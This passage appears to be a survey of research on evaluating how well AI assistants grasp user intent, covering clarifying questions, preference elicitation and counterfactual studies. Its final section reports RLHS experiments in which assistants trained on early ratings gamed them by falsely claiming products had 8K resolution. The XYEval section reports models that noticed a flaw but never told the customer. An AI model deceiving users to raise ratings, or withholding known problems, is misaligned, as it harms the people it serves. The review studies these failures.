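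XYBench's scoring allows a reply to answer the question and also suggest something better, which leaves the choice with the user. The benchmark is therefore less open to the objection than one in which an agent acts on its own guess about what the user wants. But its measure of focus still favours replies that put the user's supposed goal first, which is what the commenters complained about.

XYBench filters out cases in which the user's request is right as it stands, and every TiGanEval task has requirements that the first message omits, so a model that second-guesses every request could do well on both. A better test would pair each question with a version in which the user gives a sound reason for the same request, and would count overriding that request as a failure. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did something similar by including complete GitHub issues in their test of clarifying questions.

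In some settings, a professional has a stronger claim than the user to define what the user needs. *MedRedFlag*, by Sambara, Pu and colleagues, examines health questions that contain false assumptions. Safe practice is usually to correct the assumption and respond to the patient's actual situation. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview* scores AI tutors against teachers' judgements of whether a student needed more support or a harder challenge. A student may just want the answer, so a high score shows that the tutor taught well, not that it did what the student wanted.

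*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the guesswork by leaving the user's goal in the instruction. It takes tasks from six existing benchmarks and adds a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as a guess about which file contains a bug. The original task and its tests stay the same. The user offers the suggestion as an opinion rather than an order, so an agent that rejects it is still doing what the user asked.

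Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest relative fall, 46.7%, with its success rate on a set of command-line tasks dropping from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 67.9% to 61.7% on the same benchmark. These drops are stronger evidence of misplaced deference than a low score on XYBench, because nobody had to infer the goal.

Even this design has weaknesses. In one of the six benchmarks, the added suggestion could be a wrong interpretation of the user's question, even though a user's account of what they meant is normally the best evidence available. In a simulated airline conversation, the customer demands a supervisor after the agent correctly refuses a refund. The agent then transfers the customer, which Wu and colleagues describe as surrender, although the customer had asked for the transfer.

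Another test was whether agents told the user about a problem they had noticed, so that the user could reconsider a mistaken request. In about 92% of simulated customer service conversations, three Gemini models' reasoning identified the flaw in the request or the relevant policy. In 23% to 34% of those conversations, the models never expressed disagreement to the customer.

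## Eliciting preferences and measuring what was learned

An assistant that can question its user has to choose which questions to ask, and an evaluator has to score what the assistant learned from the answers. The score can measure how much the answers reduced the assistant's uncertainty or how much they improved its decisions. A question can greatly reduce uncertainty without improving decisions at all.

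### The value of a question

Entropy, the measure of uncertainty behind Dai and colleagues' TotalIG, is H = −Σ p log₂ p in bits, where p is the probability of each option. In the example of 100 users, 60 want only the formatting tidied and 40 also want duplicate rows deleted. An assistant that knows these shares, but nothing about the user in front of it, has an entropy of 0.97 bits, slightly less than the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question q is the average fall in entropy that its answer would bring:

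EIG(q) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y)]

Here θ is what the user wants and y is the answer. A question whose answer always reveals which job the user wants provides the full 0.97 bits.

To find out whether the question is worth asking, the evaluator also needs payoffs. Suppose the user gains 1 if the assistant does the right job, 0 if it wrongly leaves duplicates, and −5 if it wrongly deletes rows. Tidying only the formatting yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average. Deleting duplicates as well yields 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−5) = −2.6. Without asking, the assistant should therefore leave the duplicates and expect 0.6. If it knew what each user wanted, it would always get 1. The difference, 0.4, is the expected value of perfect information:

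EVPI = E_θ[max_a U(θ, a)] − max_a E_θ[U(θ, a)]

U(θ, a) is the payoff of action a for a user who wants θ. No question about the user's wishes can improve the decision by more than this. A question that settles the matter is worth asking if the time and annoyance it causes the user total less than 0.4, measured on the same scale as U.

Many clarifying questions resolve only part of the ambiguity. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of such a question as the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus that of the best action now. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking each question, asks the one with the highest result, and acts once no result is positive.

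An answer can be informative without changing what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant asks whether the rows came from a web form that sometimes saves entries twice. Half the users say yes, and 80% of them want the duplicates deleted. None of the users who say no want them deleted. The answer provides an average of 0.61 bits of information about what the user wants, but even after a yes, deleting the rows has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, while leaving them has an expected score of 0.2. The assistant should delete rows only if it is more than 86% sure the user wants that, so it leaves the duplicates whatever the answer, and asking doesn't improve its expected score. If wrong deletions scored 0 instead of −5, asking would raise the expected score by 0.3. A measure of certainty alone, such as TotalIG, would rate the question the same in both cases.

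### Informative questions and better results

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) measured improvements in both the questions a model asks and how it uses the answers. It used a version of the game Battleship in which a player can ask yes-or-no questions about the hidden ships before firing. Language models proposed several questions, and a program picked the one with the highest expected information gain. For Llama 4 Scout, a small model from Meta, this cut the share of redundant questions from 18.5% to 0.2%. But its F1 score for hitting ships, which started at 0.37, rose by less than 0.03 because the model didn't turn the useful answers into good moves. The score reached 0.76 when the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask.

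*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of choosing questions more directly. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists several guesses at what the user means, simulates the user's answers, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a penalty for asking. With GPT-5.4 mini on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, choosing questions to reduce uncertainty led to answers of similar quality but took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. These results come from simulated users, and REVOIR plans only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

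REVOIR also accounts for users' ability to correct a finished answer. In the spreadsheet example, if the assistant asks everyone first, each user spends effort c on answering. If it tidies the formatting and waits for complaints, only the 40 users who want the duplicates deleted spend effort k on a correction. The average payoff is 1 − c if it asks and 1 − 0.4k if it waits, so when correcting is as easy as answering, it is better not to ask. This assumes that users notice the remaining duplicates. The same reasoning would not justify deleting rows first unless users could easily get them back.

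### Predicting choices the system has not seen

The assistant estimates information gain and value from its own probabilities, which can be wrong. An evaluator can check these probabilities by holding back some of the user's choices and testing whether the assistant predicts them.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for language models that ask open-ended questions. Its 388 participants spent up to five minutes conveying which articles they would read, when they thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Some answered questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a description of what they wanted or labelled examples. Each participant then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the record of the earlier session.

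The score, p(correct), is the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's answer. If GPT-4 predicted a yes with probability 0.8, it scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues compared this with its score before the session and measured how quickly the score rose. GPT-4's questions did better than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed counted. Participants generally found answering the questions no more tiring than writing a description, and often less so.

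Predictions based on written descriptions of acceptable email addresses were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Checking a stated rule against held-out choices can therefore show that the rule is incomplete, which an evaluator who treated it as ground truth would miss.

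However, a predictor can raise its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. A predictor that is 60% sure of a yes has an expected score of 0.52 if it reports 60%, but 0.60 if it reports 100%. A logarithmic score avoids this because a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds.

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic objective to train a model on other people's answers to past questionnaires. For a new person, the model picks the questions that should most reduce its uncertainty about answers it has not yet seen. The questioning is then tested by how well the model predicts those answers. For example, a pollster might ask someone five questions to predict their answers to a thousand.

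Choices alone can leave the reason for a preference unclear. A user who picks the workbook with duplicates may have wanted the duplicate rows or just liked the header. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list a few features that might matter in a choice, such as a film's emotional depth. After each choice, the system could show people what it had inferred about these features and let them correct it. In preregistered experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, focusing on these features improved predictions of held-out choices, and people's corrections could improve them further.

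Correctly predicting someone's preferences doesn't show that they will like what a system does with the prediction. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people talked to four models, including one trained on their own earlier preferences. They ranked the models by how much they liked them and, separately, by how personalised the models seemed. Held-out accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so a system that predicts 95 of a user's 100 choices about spreadsheets could score 95% even if the five it gets wrong are the ones that involve deleting rows.

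### Ask2Decide

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark that scores questions by their effect on a decision. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, who plays the user, knows facts about the day that are missing from the records. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The agent can revise a rejected plan twice, but its first plan determines its main score.

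Optimisation software (a "solver") works out which of the hidden facts matter. It first gives each plan x a loss ℓ. The loss is 1 if the plan cannot work, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. It then calculates the regret of a fact h:

Δ_h = min_x max{ℓ(x; without h), ℓ(x; with h)}

The regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether h holds. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero. In a sweet-making task, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so an agent loses nothing by never asking about the price.

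The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In one task, the records list a vehicle's return deadline as 11:40, but the real deadline is 10:00. Not knowing the real deadline leads to a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret instead rises from zero to 0.141.

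Tang and colleagues pair many of the facts that matter with "twins", facts of the same form about another object that don't change the best plan. For example, a second vehicle's deadline of 10:40 is a twin of the first vehicle's deadline. An agent that asks about everything should find both kinds of fact equally often, while one that works out what its plan depends on should find more of the facts that matter.

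| Model | Questions per task | Decision-changing facts found | Twins found | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three models that regularly asked questions found 39% to 52% of the decision-changing facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. These figures include facts that the operator volunteered. Each model attempted each task once, so the small differences between the two rates are uncertain. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average but found 37% of the decision-changing facts and 39% of the twins.

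The last two columns show that missing information did more damage than poor planning. GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when told everything, but 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out when it had to ask for information. Rejections then helped all four models. Even for GLM, which asked almost nothing, loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. Scoring the final plan would therefore credit an agent for learning from rejection as well as for asking.

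Finding a twin doesn't always mean the question was poor. The solver usually calculates regret from the true fact, which the agent doesn't know when it asks. A deadline of 10:40 for the second vehicle changes nothing, but a deadline of 9:00 might have, so asking could have been sensible given what the agent knew. A fairer label would average over the answers the operator might plausibly have given, as the value-of-information calculation does.

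### Human and simulated replies

Tang and colleagues also recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. The participants weren't professional dispatchers or nurses, so the researchers gave them a check of each plan and notes containing the hidden facts.

When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator left out that fact in only 7% of its replies. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out 33% of the time with people and 48% of the time with that simulator. After revisions, the figures were 8% and 6%, a difference of only a few runs. Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulator, which left out the fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans.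 The results in the table, including the discovery rates, come from this simulator rather than from conversations with people.

The 43% applies to replies to a wrong plan, and answers to direct questions may be more complete. But suppose answers about the duplicate rows were just as unhelpful, so that 57% settled the matter and the rest gave the assistant no information. Asking would then have an expected value of 0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × 0.6 = 0.83 before subtracting any penalty for asking, compared with 0.6 for acting at once. The largest penalty at which asking is still worthwhile would fall from 0.4 to about 0.23.

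Some clarifying questions don't help because the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask questions about software tasks that a typical user can answer and whose answers affect the task. With a simulated user, its questions helped a coding agent as much as GPT-5's did, although it asked 41% fewer.

### Questions that shape the preference

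These calculations assume that the user has a preference before anyone asks about it. Experiments published in 1971 by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a small win and another with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Such reversals suggest that people partly construct their preferences while answering, and that the form of the question affects the result. An evaluator who asks users to choose between two workbooks might therefore get a different answer key from one who asks them to rate each workbook separately.

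Questions can also bring up considerations that people had not thought of. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), nine participants reported that a coding assistant's questions had done this, and one thought they would otherwise have missed at least five decisions. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of who should receive a donated kidney, four participants changed their minds about whether a patient characteristic mattered as they reasoned about it. Two of them changed their minds about the patient's dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

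Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect and didn't find one. People questioned by GPT-4 judged the new cases much like people who had written descriptions. But writing a description also makes people think about what they want, so both groups may have formed preferences during the task. The comparison also used the share of each group that said yes, which would stay the same if as many people switched from yes to no as from no to yes.

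If questions shape preferences, a high score on held-out choices is harder to interpret, because a system could get a high score by steering people towards simple preferences that are easy to predict. To detect this, an evaluator could randomly assign some people to make the held-out choices without being questioned first, and compare their choices with everyone else's.

The order of the questions may matter too. Suppose an assistant asks a user whether an auditor will see the workbook and then whether to delete the duplicates. The first question may make the user more cautious about the second, whereas the same user might approve the deletion if asked about it first. Wang and colleagues assume that earlier questions don't affect later answers, and shuffle the questions in their training data. Shuffling stops the model from depending on one order, but if order affects people's answers, the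 model learns an average of the answers given under different orders. An evaluator can test the assumption by giving two random groups the same questions in different orders.

### People who change their answers

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently people answer the same question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions with up to three days between them. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

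This limits how well any system can predict held-out choices. Suppose a person gives their usual answer 90% of the time, with independent lapses. A system that knows the usual answer will be right 90% of the time, but the person's own earlier answer will match a later one only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A system with 85% accuracy would predict the person better than their own previous answer does. An evaluator who treated every recorded choice as certain might still consider 85% mediocre. In the kidney study, models trained on one person's choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

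Some changes in a person's answers are noise, such as lapses of attention, while others reflect a real change of mind. The kidney study recorded what people chose but not why, so its data could not reliably separate the two for individuals. Repeating questions within a session and across sessions gives some evidence of which is happening. If a person's answers vary as much within an hour as they do over two weeks, noise is the more likely explanation. If the answers agree within each session but differ between sessions, the person has probably changed their mind.

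## Changing the intent, the context or the moment of judgement

Asking people the same question twice shows how much their answers vary when nothing has changed. A counterfactual comparison changes one factor, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the output or the verdict changes too. Suppose an assistant deletes duplicate rows for a user who wanted them deleted. It may do the same for every user. An evaluator can check by giving it the same workbook with a request from someone who wants the rows kept. If it deletes them again, it matched the first user's intent only by chance.

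An assistant's output should change when the user wants something different, but not when the user only changes the wording, such as writing "tidy" instead of "clean up". If two factors change at once, the evaluator can't tell which one affected the output. Studies with real users often have this problem.

### Assigning people an intent

The term "counterfactual user study" covers several designs. Researchers can assign people an intent that the AI can't see, show one user the outputs for different interpretations of a request, or decide at random whether the AI asks questions before it responds.

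Assigning people an intent gives the evaluator a known target. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) showed each of 1,893 people one of 15 images and asked them to reproduce it by writing prompts for a randomly assigned image generator. The generator never received the target image. The researchers scored each generated image by its similarity to the target, calculated from a neural network's numerical representations of both.

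People came closer to the target with DALL-E 3 than with the older DALL-E 2. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues also ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. If Q is the average similarity, the improvement has two parts:

gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

The first bracket, in which only the model changes, accounted for 51% of the gain. The second, in which only the prompts change, accounted for the other 49%, because people with the better model had learned to write prompts that suited it. A benchmark that tests every model on the same stored prompts would not measure that 49%.

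In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without their knowledge before DALL-E 3 received them. This erased 58% of the improvement. GPT-4 typically added detail or rephrased the prompt, and since it hadn't seen the target, any detail it added was a guess. Someone who asks for a beach at sunset in everyday use might be happy with invented palm trees, but in this study any invented detail could make the image less like the target, because the user wanted an exact match. Participants also had no use for the image beyond a bonus for the closest copies, so the study provides little evidence about people who are still deciding what they want.

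### Showing one user rival outputs

A direct test of "clean up this spreadsheet" would be to prepare both workbooks, one with the duplicates and one without, and ask the person who sent the request which one they meant. There is little evidence from this design. The closest study, *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), analysed data from 211 people. Each participant continued a conversation with a prompt of their own. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo then assigned the prompt to one of 24 kinds of intent, such as a factual query or a request for help with a decision, and the participant confirmed or corrected the label.

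The model also rewrote the prompt using a template for that kind of intent. Participants chose between answers to their original prompt and the rewritten one, without knowing which was which. GPT-4 Turbo identified the kind of intent correctly 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75%. Even when the model identified it correctly, people tended to prefer the answer to their original prompt. A label such as "decision support" doesn't specify which considerations matter to the person deciding, so a template based on it can add little about what they want.

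Both answers were attempts at the same reading, however, so Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested a method of rewriting prompts rather than a choice between readings. A study that compared different readings would face another difficulty, because a user who sees both workbooks learns that the request had two readings and may choose one that had never occurred to them. To measure this effect, an evaluator could show some users both workbooks and others only one, then compare how the two groups judge the workbook they both saw.

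### Randomising whether the AI asks

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, randomly assigned 180 people to an assistant that answered straight away or to one that first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, each with three fixed requirements. The researchers had prepared the assistant's three answers in advance. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one.

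| Measure | Answered straight away | Asked questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating of how well the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

When the assistant asked questions, acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 points for flawed ones. People became more willing to accept answers but hardly any better at telling good ones from bad. An evaluator who measured only satisfaction or acceptance would therefore give the assistant that asked questions credit for flawed answers.

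People who had answered questions also accepted a larger share of flawed answers when the error concerned a topic they had discussed (60%) than when it concerned something else (43%). For example, someone might say they want to install the lock themselves, then receive a plan for a lock that they can install but that arrives a week after the deadline. Because the plan follows the preference they just expressed, they may be less likely to check the date.

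The assistant asked one group questions and then gave answers that followed each participant's stated preferences. It didn't ask the other group, whose answers were based on preferences that a program had picked at random. The first group may have been more satisfied because the answers suited them better, because the assistant had asked, or both. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. A third group could help if its members recorded their preferences days earlier and then received tailored answers without any questions from the assistant.

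In other studies, people brought their own requests. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two assistants in random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked a clarifying question in its first reply in 8% of conversations, and a version trained to seek context did so in 88%. People found the context-seeking version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. That version also displayed its answer in a separate column, so the study measures the combined effect of the questions and the layout. The ratings can't show whether the health information was correct.

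A rise in satisfaction is hardest to interpret when the questions help to form the intent. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) compared handwritten prompts with a system that asked people to choose among sample pictures. The study had 128 participants, who brought their own ideas for images. Those who used the system rated the match between the final image and their intention 19.8% higher. The choices also helped some of them discover preferences they hadn't been able to put into words. The system may therefore have brought the image closer to the intention, the intention closer to the image, or both, and a rating at the end can't show which.

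### Separating the effects of intent and wording

Evaluators can also make counterfactual comparisons without any users, by changing the request and measuring how the output responds. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, test whether a model's answers change when the intent changes and stay the same when only the wording does. They split the variance of the answers into three shares that add up to 1:

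intent share = Var_I(E[v | I])

wording share = E_I[Var_p(E[v | p])]

residual share = E_I[E_p(Var(v | p))]

Here I is the intent, p is a prompt that expresses it, and v is the model's numerical answer divided by the standard deviation of all its answers in that domain. The inner variance or average is over the prompts for a single intent.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model how many hours a small and a large spreadsheet job will take. The evaluator words each question in two ways and asks each version many times. The two wordings get average answers of 2 and 4 hours for the small job, and 8 and 10 for the large one. The jobs therefore average 3 and 9 hours, and the overall average is 6. Repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 1.

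| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Average of (3 − 6)² and (9 − 6)² | 9 | 82% |
| Wording | Each prompt's average is 1 hour from its job's average | 1 | 9% |
| Residual | Variance of repeated answers to one prompt | 1 | 9% |

Kunievsky and Evans also calculate what fraction of the variance explained by the request comes from intent. They divide the intent share by the sum of the intent and wording shares, which here gives 9/10, or 0.9. Their overall index is the harmonic mean of this figure and the intent share, just as F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example, the index is 0.86.

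Their experiment used questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, in areas such as transport, personal finance and nutrition. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and varied details, such as a person's income, to create 12 intents for each task. The researchers then produced ten wordings of each by translating the question through a chain of languages and back into English. Five open models answered every prompt 25 times, giving about 1.77 million responses.

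Intent accounted for roughly 20% of the variance in the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and around 50% in the three larger ones. Size mattered less beyond that point, since a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did nearly as well as a LLaMA model with 70 billion. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. This matters for fairness, because two people who want the same thing could get different answers if one writes in a dialect or a second language. None of the five was among the strongest models of 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

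The shares also depend on how different the evaluator makes the intents. Suppose the large job were only slightly larger than the small one, so that its two prompts produced average answers of 4 and 6 hours instead of 8 and 10. The variance due to intent would fall from 9 to 1, and each share would be a third, even though the model would be exactly as sensitive to wording as before. The method can compare models on the same prompts, but a score of 50% on one set of questions and 80% on another doesn't mean that a model understood the second set better.

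More seriously, a high intent share doesn't show that the model understood the intent correctly. If the model answered 8 and 10 hours for the small job and 2 and 4 for the large one, every share would stay the same. For outputs in categories, such as keeping or deleting rows, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, but an assistant that always deleted rows when told to keep them and kept them when told to delete them would still have an intent share of 100%. They present their measure as a complement to accuracy. They argue that a model trained on data from 2020 could give outdated but consistent answers about 2023 and still have understood the questions. That is possible, but a model that misunderstood the questions in the same way each time could equally give consistent answers.

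The method also can't handle ambiguous requests, because it assigns each prompt a single intent. If two users type "clean up this spreadsheet" but want different results, the decomposition would count them as one case.

### Removing one part of a request

An ablation study removes the parts of a request one at a time to find out what each contributes. The evaluator still has the full request, which can serve as the ground truth that the variance decomposition lacks. For *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Peng (2026) wrote 30 requests for travel plans, business analyses and technical documents. Each specified eight things: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and the tone. Peng always kept the "what" and removed each of the other seven in turn. Six models produced 2,880 outputs in Chinese, English and Japanese.

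DeepSeek-V3 gave each output an overall mark from 1 to 5. It also marked how well the output matched each part of the full request, and Peng combined these marks into a fidelity score between 0 and 1. An overall mark can hide a missing detail. Of the Chinese outputs, 25.7% had a perfect overall mark but a fidelity score below 0.8, as did 58.6% of the English outputs that had both scores. One output received full marks even though the intended audience was missing entirely.

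These percentages include outputs from complete requests, so they don't show that removing information caused the mismatches. The comparison between complete and shortened requests gives a much less striking result. Peng divided the 2,520 shortened cases by their score after the removal. Fidelity rose by an average of 0.118 in the 795 cases that scored at least 0.7 and fell by an average of 0.061 in the other 1,725, which implies an overall average fall of less than 0.005. The rise in the first group is weak evidence that models can do better with less information, because Peng selected that group for its high scores after the removal.

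The test results are nearly the opposite of what we would expect if, as Peng concludes, models tend to fill a gap with plausible content that isn't what the user specified. In that case, removing a part should usually lower fidelity, but the output should still contain something in its place. In 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the language, the tests supported the prediction that a removal would make the corresponding content less likely to appear at all. They supported the prediction of lower fidelity in only 0% to 22% of cases.

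Two research collaborators checked 60 outputs. They gave an average overall mark of 3.12 to the 25 outputs with a perfect automated mark and low fidelity. But they were generally stricter than DeepSeek-V3, and gave only 3.90 to outputs that had scored well on both measures. Their overall marks agreed no more than chance would predict, while their marks for individual parts were more consistent and tracked the automated ones fairly well. These results are modest evidence for scoring each part of an intent separately.

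*Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) reports that 50 people working on their own tasks were more satisfied with prompts expanded into this eight-part format than with simple prompts (4.04 against 3.16 out of 5). The two kinds of prompt also differed in length and detail, so the result can't show that these eight parts are the right ones. Peng works for a company whose platform expands short prompts into this format.

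### Giving context to the rater, the model or both

The wording of a request can also stay the same while the person making it changes. Malaviya and colleagues used language models to invent users for the 1,881 queries that all three of their models had classified as needing context. Each user was described by answers to follow-up questions, averaging about nine per query. For someone baking a first pumpkin pie, the questions covered dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available.

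They then compared pairs of models in three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the raters received the context. In the second, only the raters received it, so they judged the same outputs with more information. In the third, the models also received the context and wrote new outputs. Three people judged each of 100 queries for three pairs of models in all three conditions, producing 2,700 ratings. Language models judged the full set. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model in a pair won. The rest were ties.

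| Models compared | Raters | No context | Context for raters only | Context for models and raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Automated judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Automated judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
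| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Automated judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can reverse rankings, but the effect depends on who receives it. When only the human raters had it, the leader stayed the same in all three pairs. Two of their rankings reversed only when the models had it too. The raters were then judging new outputs, so the reversals suggest that GPT-4o and Gemma were better than their rivals at using information about the user, not that people changed their minds about the original outputs. Context had more effect on automated judges. When only they had it, the leader changed in every pair, although Claude's initial lead over Llama was only 0.3 points.

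Raters also agreed more when they had context. Agreement here means the average share of raters who chose the most popular verdict. Among human raters, it was 66% to 71% without context, 71% to 75% when only the raters had context, and 74% to 76% when the models had it too. Only one of these six increases was statistically significant. Among automated judges, agreement rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, and all six increases were significant.

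The human figures are low for this measure. Three people who chose between two outputs by flipping coins would average 75%, because all three would agree a quarter of the time and two of them would agree the rest of the time. If they could also choose a tie, and each of the three options were equally likely, they would average 63%. Without context, people may have agreed little more than if they had guessed, which supports the claim that they had no common idea of what the user wanted.

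The context may not explain all of the improvement, however. Raters who received context had to check each output against every follow-up answer before choosing a winner, while raters without context simply chose. The checklist alone might have made raters more careful or their judgements more alike. A cleaner comparison would give both groups a checklist, with general questions about the output for the group without context.

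Raters with context based 5 to 7 percentage points fewer of their explanations on surface qualities such as style and length. This suggests that they were judging whether the output suited the person, though the finding relies on GPT-4o's classification of the explanations.

Malaviya and colleagues also used the method to study which people a model's default answers suit. They had GPT-4o answer queries without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer's relevance to different kinds of people. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also seemed to suit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults best. Human ratings of 75 queries correlated moderately with Gemini's on age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly on income (0.28), so the finding about income is the least reliable.

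A default that suits some people better than others is an interpretation of the request, even if nobody chose it deliberately. In the example of 100 users, an assistant that always tidies only the formatting in effect assumes that every user belongs to the group of 60. Scoring each group separately would show which users are poorly served by that assumption, which an average score would hide. But the people in this study were invented, so the results show how verdicts change for plausible users, not how often real users have those needs.

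### Verdicts before and after the consequences

The same person can also judge the same output differently at different times. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which ratings of a model's outputs serve as the reward. Raters usually judge an output before it has had any consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simulating the consequences before asking for the rating.

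Their argument is that an early rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the assistant can influence. In simplified form, the two values are:

value before the outcome = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

value after the outcome = E[U(s)], with s drawn from a forecast that doesn't depend on what the assistant said

Here s is the state of the world and U(s) is how good that state is for the user. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a buyer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. It doesn't, but the assistant has left the buyer 95% sure that it does. Before the buyer finds out, the purchase seems worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but its real value is −1. An assistant trained on ratings given before the buyer finds out can increase its reward just by making the buyer more optimistic.

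This happened in simulations with small Llama models as shopping assistants and a larger one as the customer. As the assistants were trained on early ratings, satisfaction rose while the customers' results got worse. In one conversation, the assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. An assistant trained on ratings given after simulated consequences correctly said that none of the products had 8K resolution.

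Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and gave each a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The participants couldn't see the products' features, so they questioned one of the two trained assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it. Both buyers and non-buyers gave a second rating.

| Measure | Assistant trained on early ratings | Assistant trained on later ratings |
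|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The first ratings made the two assistants look equally good, although one was harming its users. First ratings correlated with benefit for the assistant trained on later ratings, but not significantly for the other. Early ratings may therefore be useful when an assistant is honest, but an evaluator can't tell from the ratings alone whether it is.

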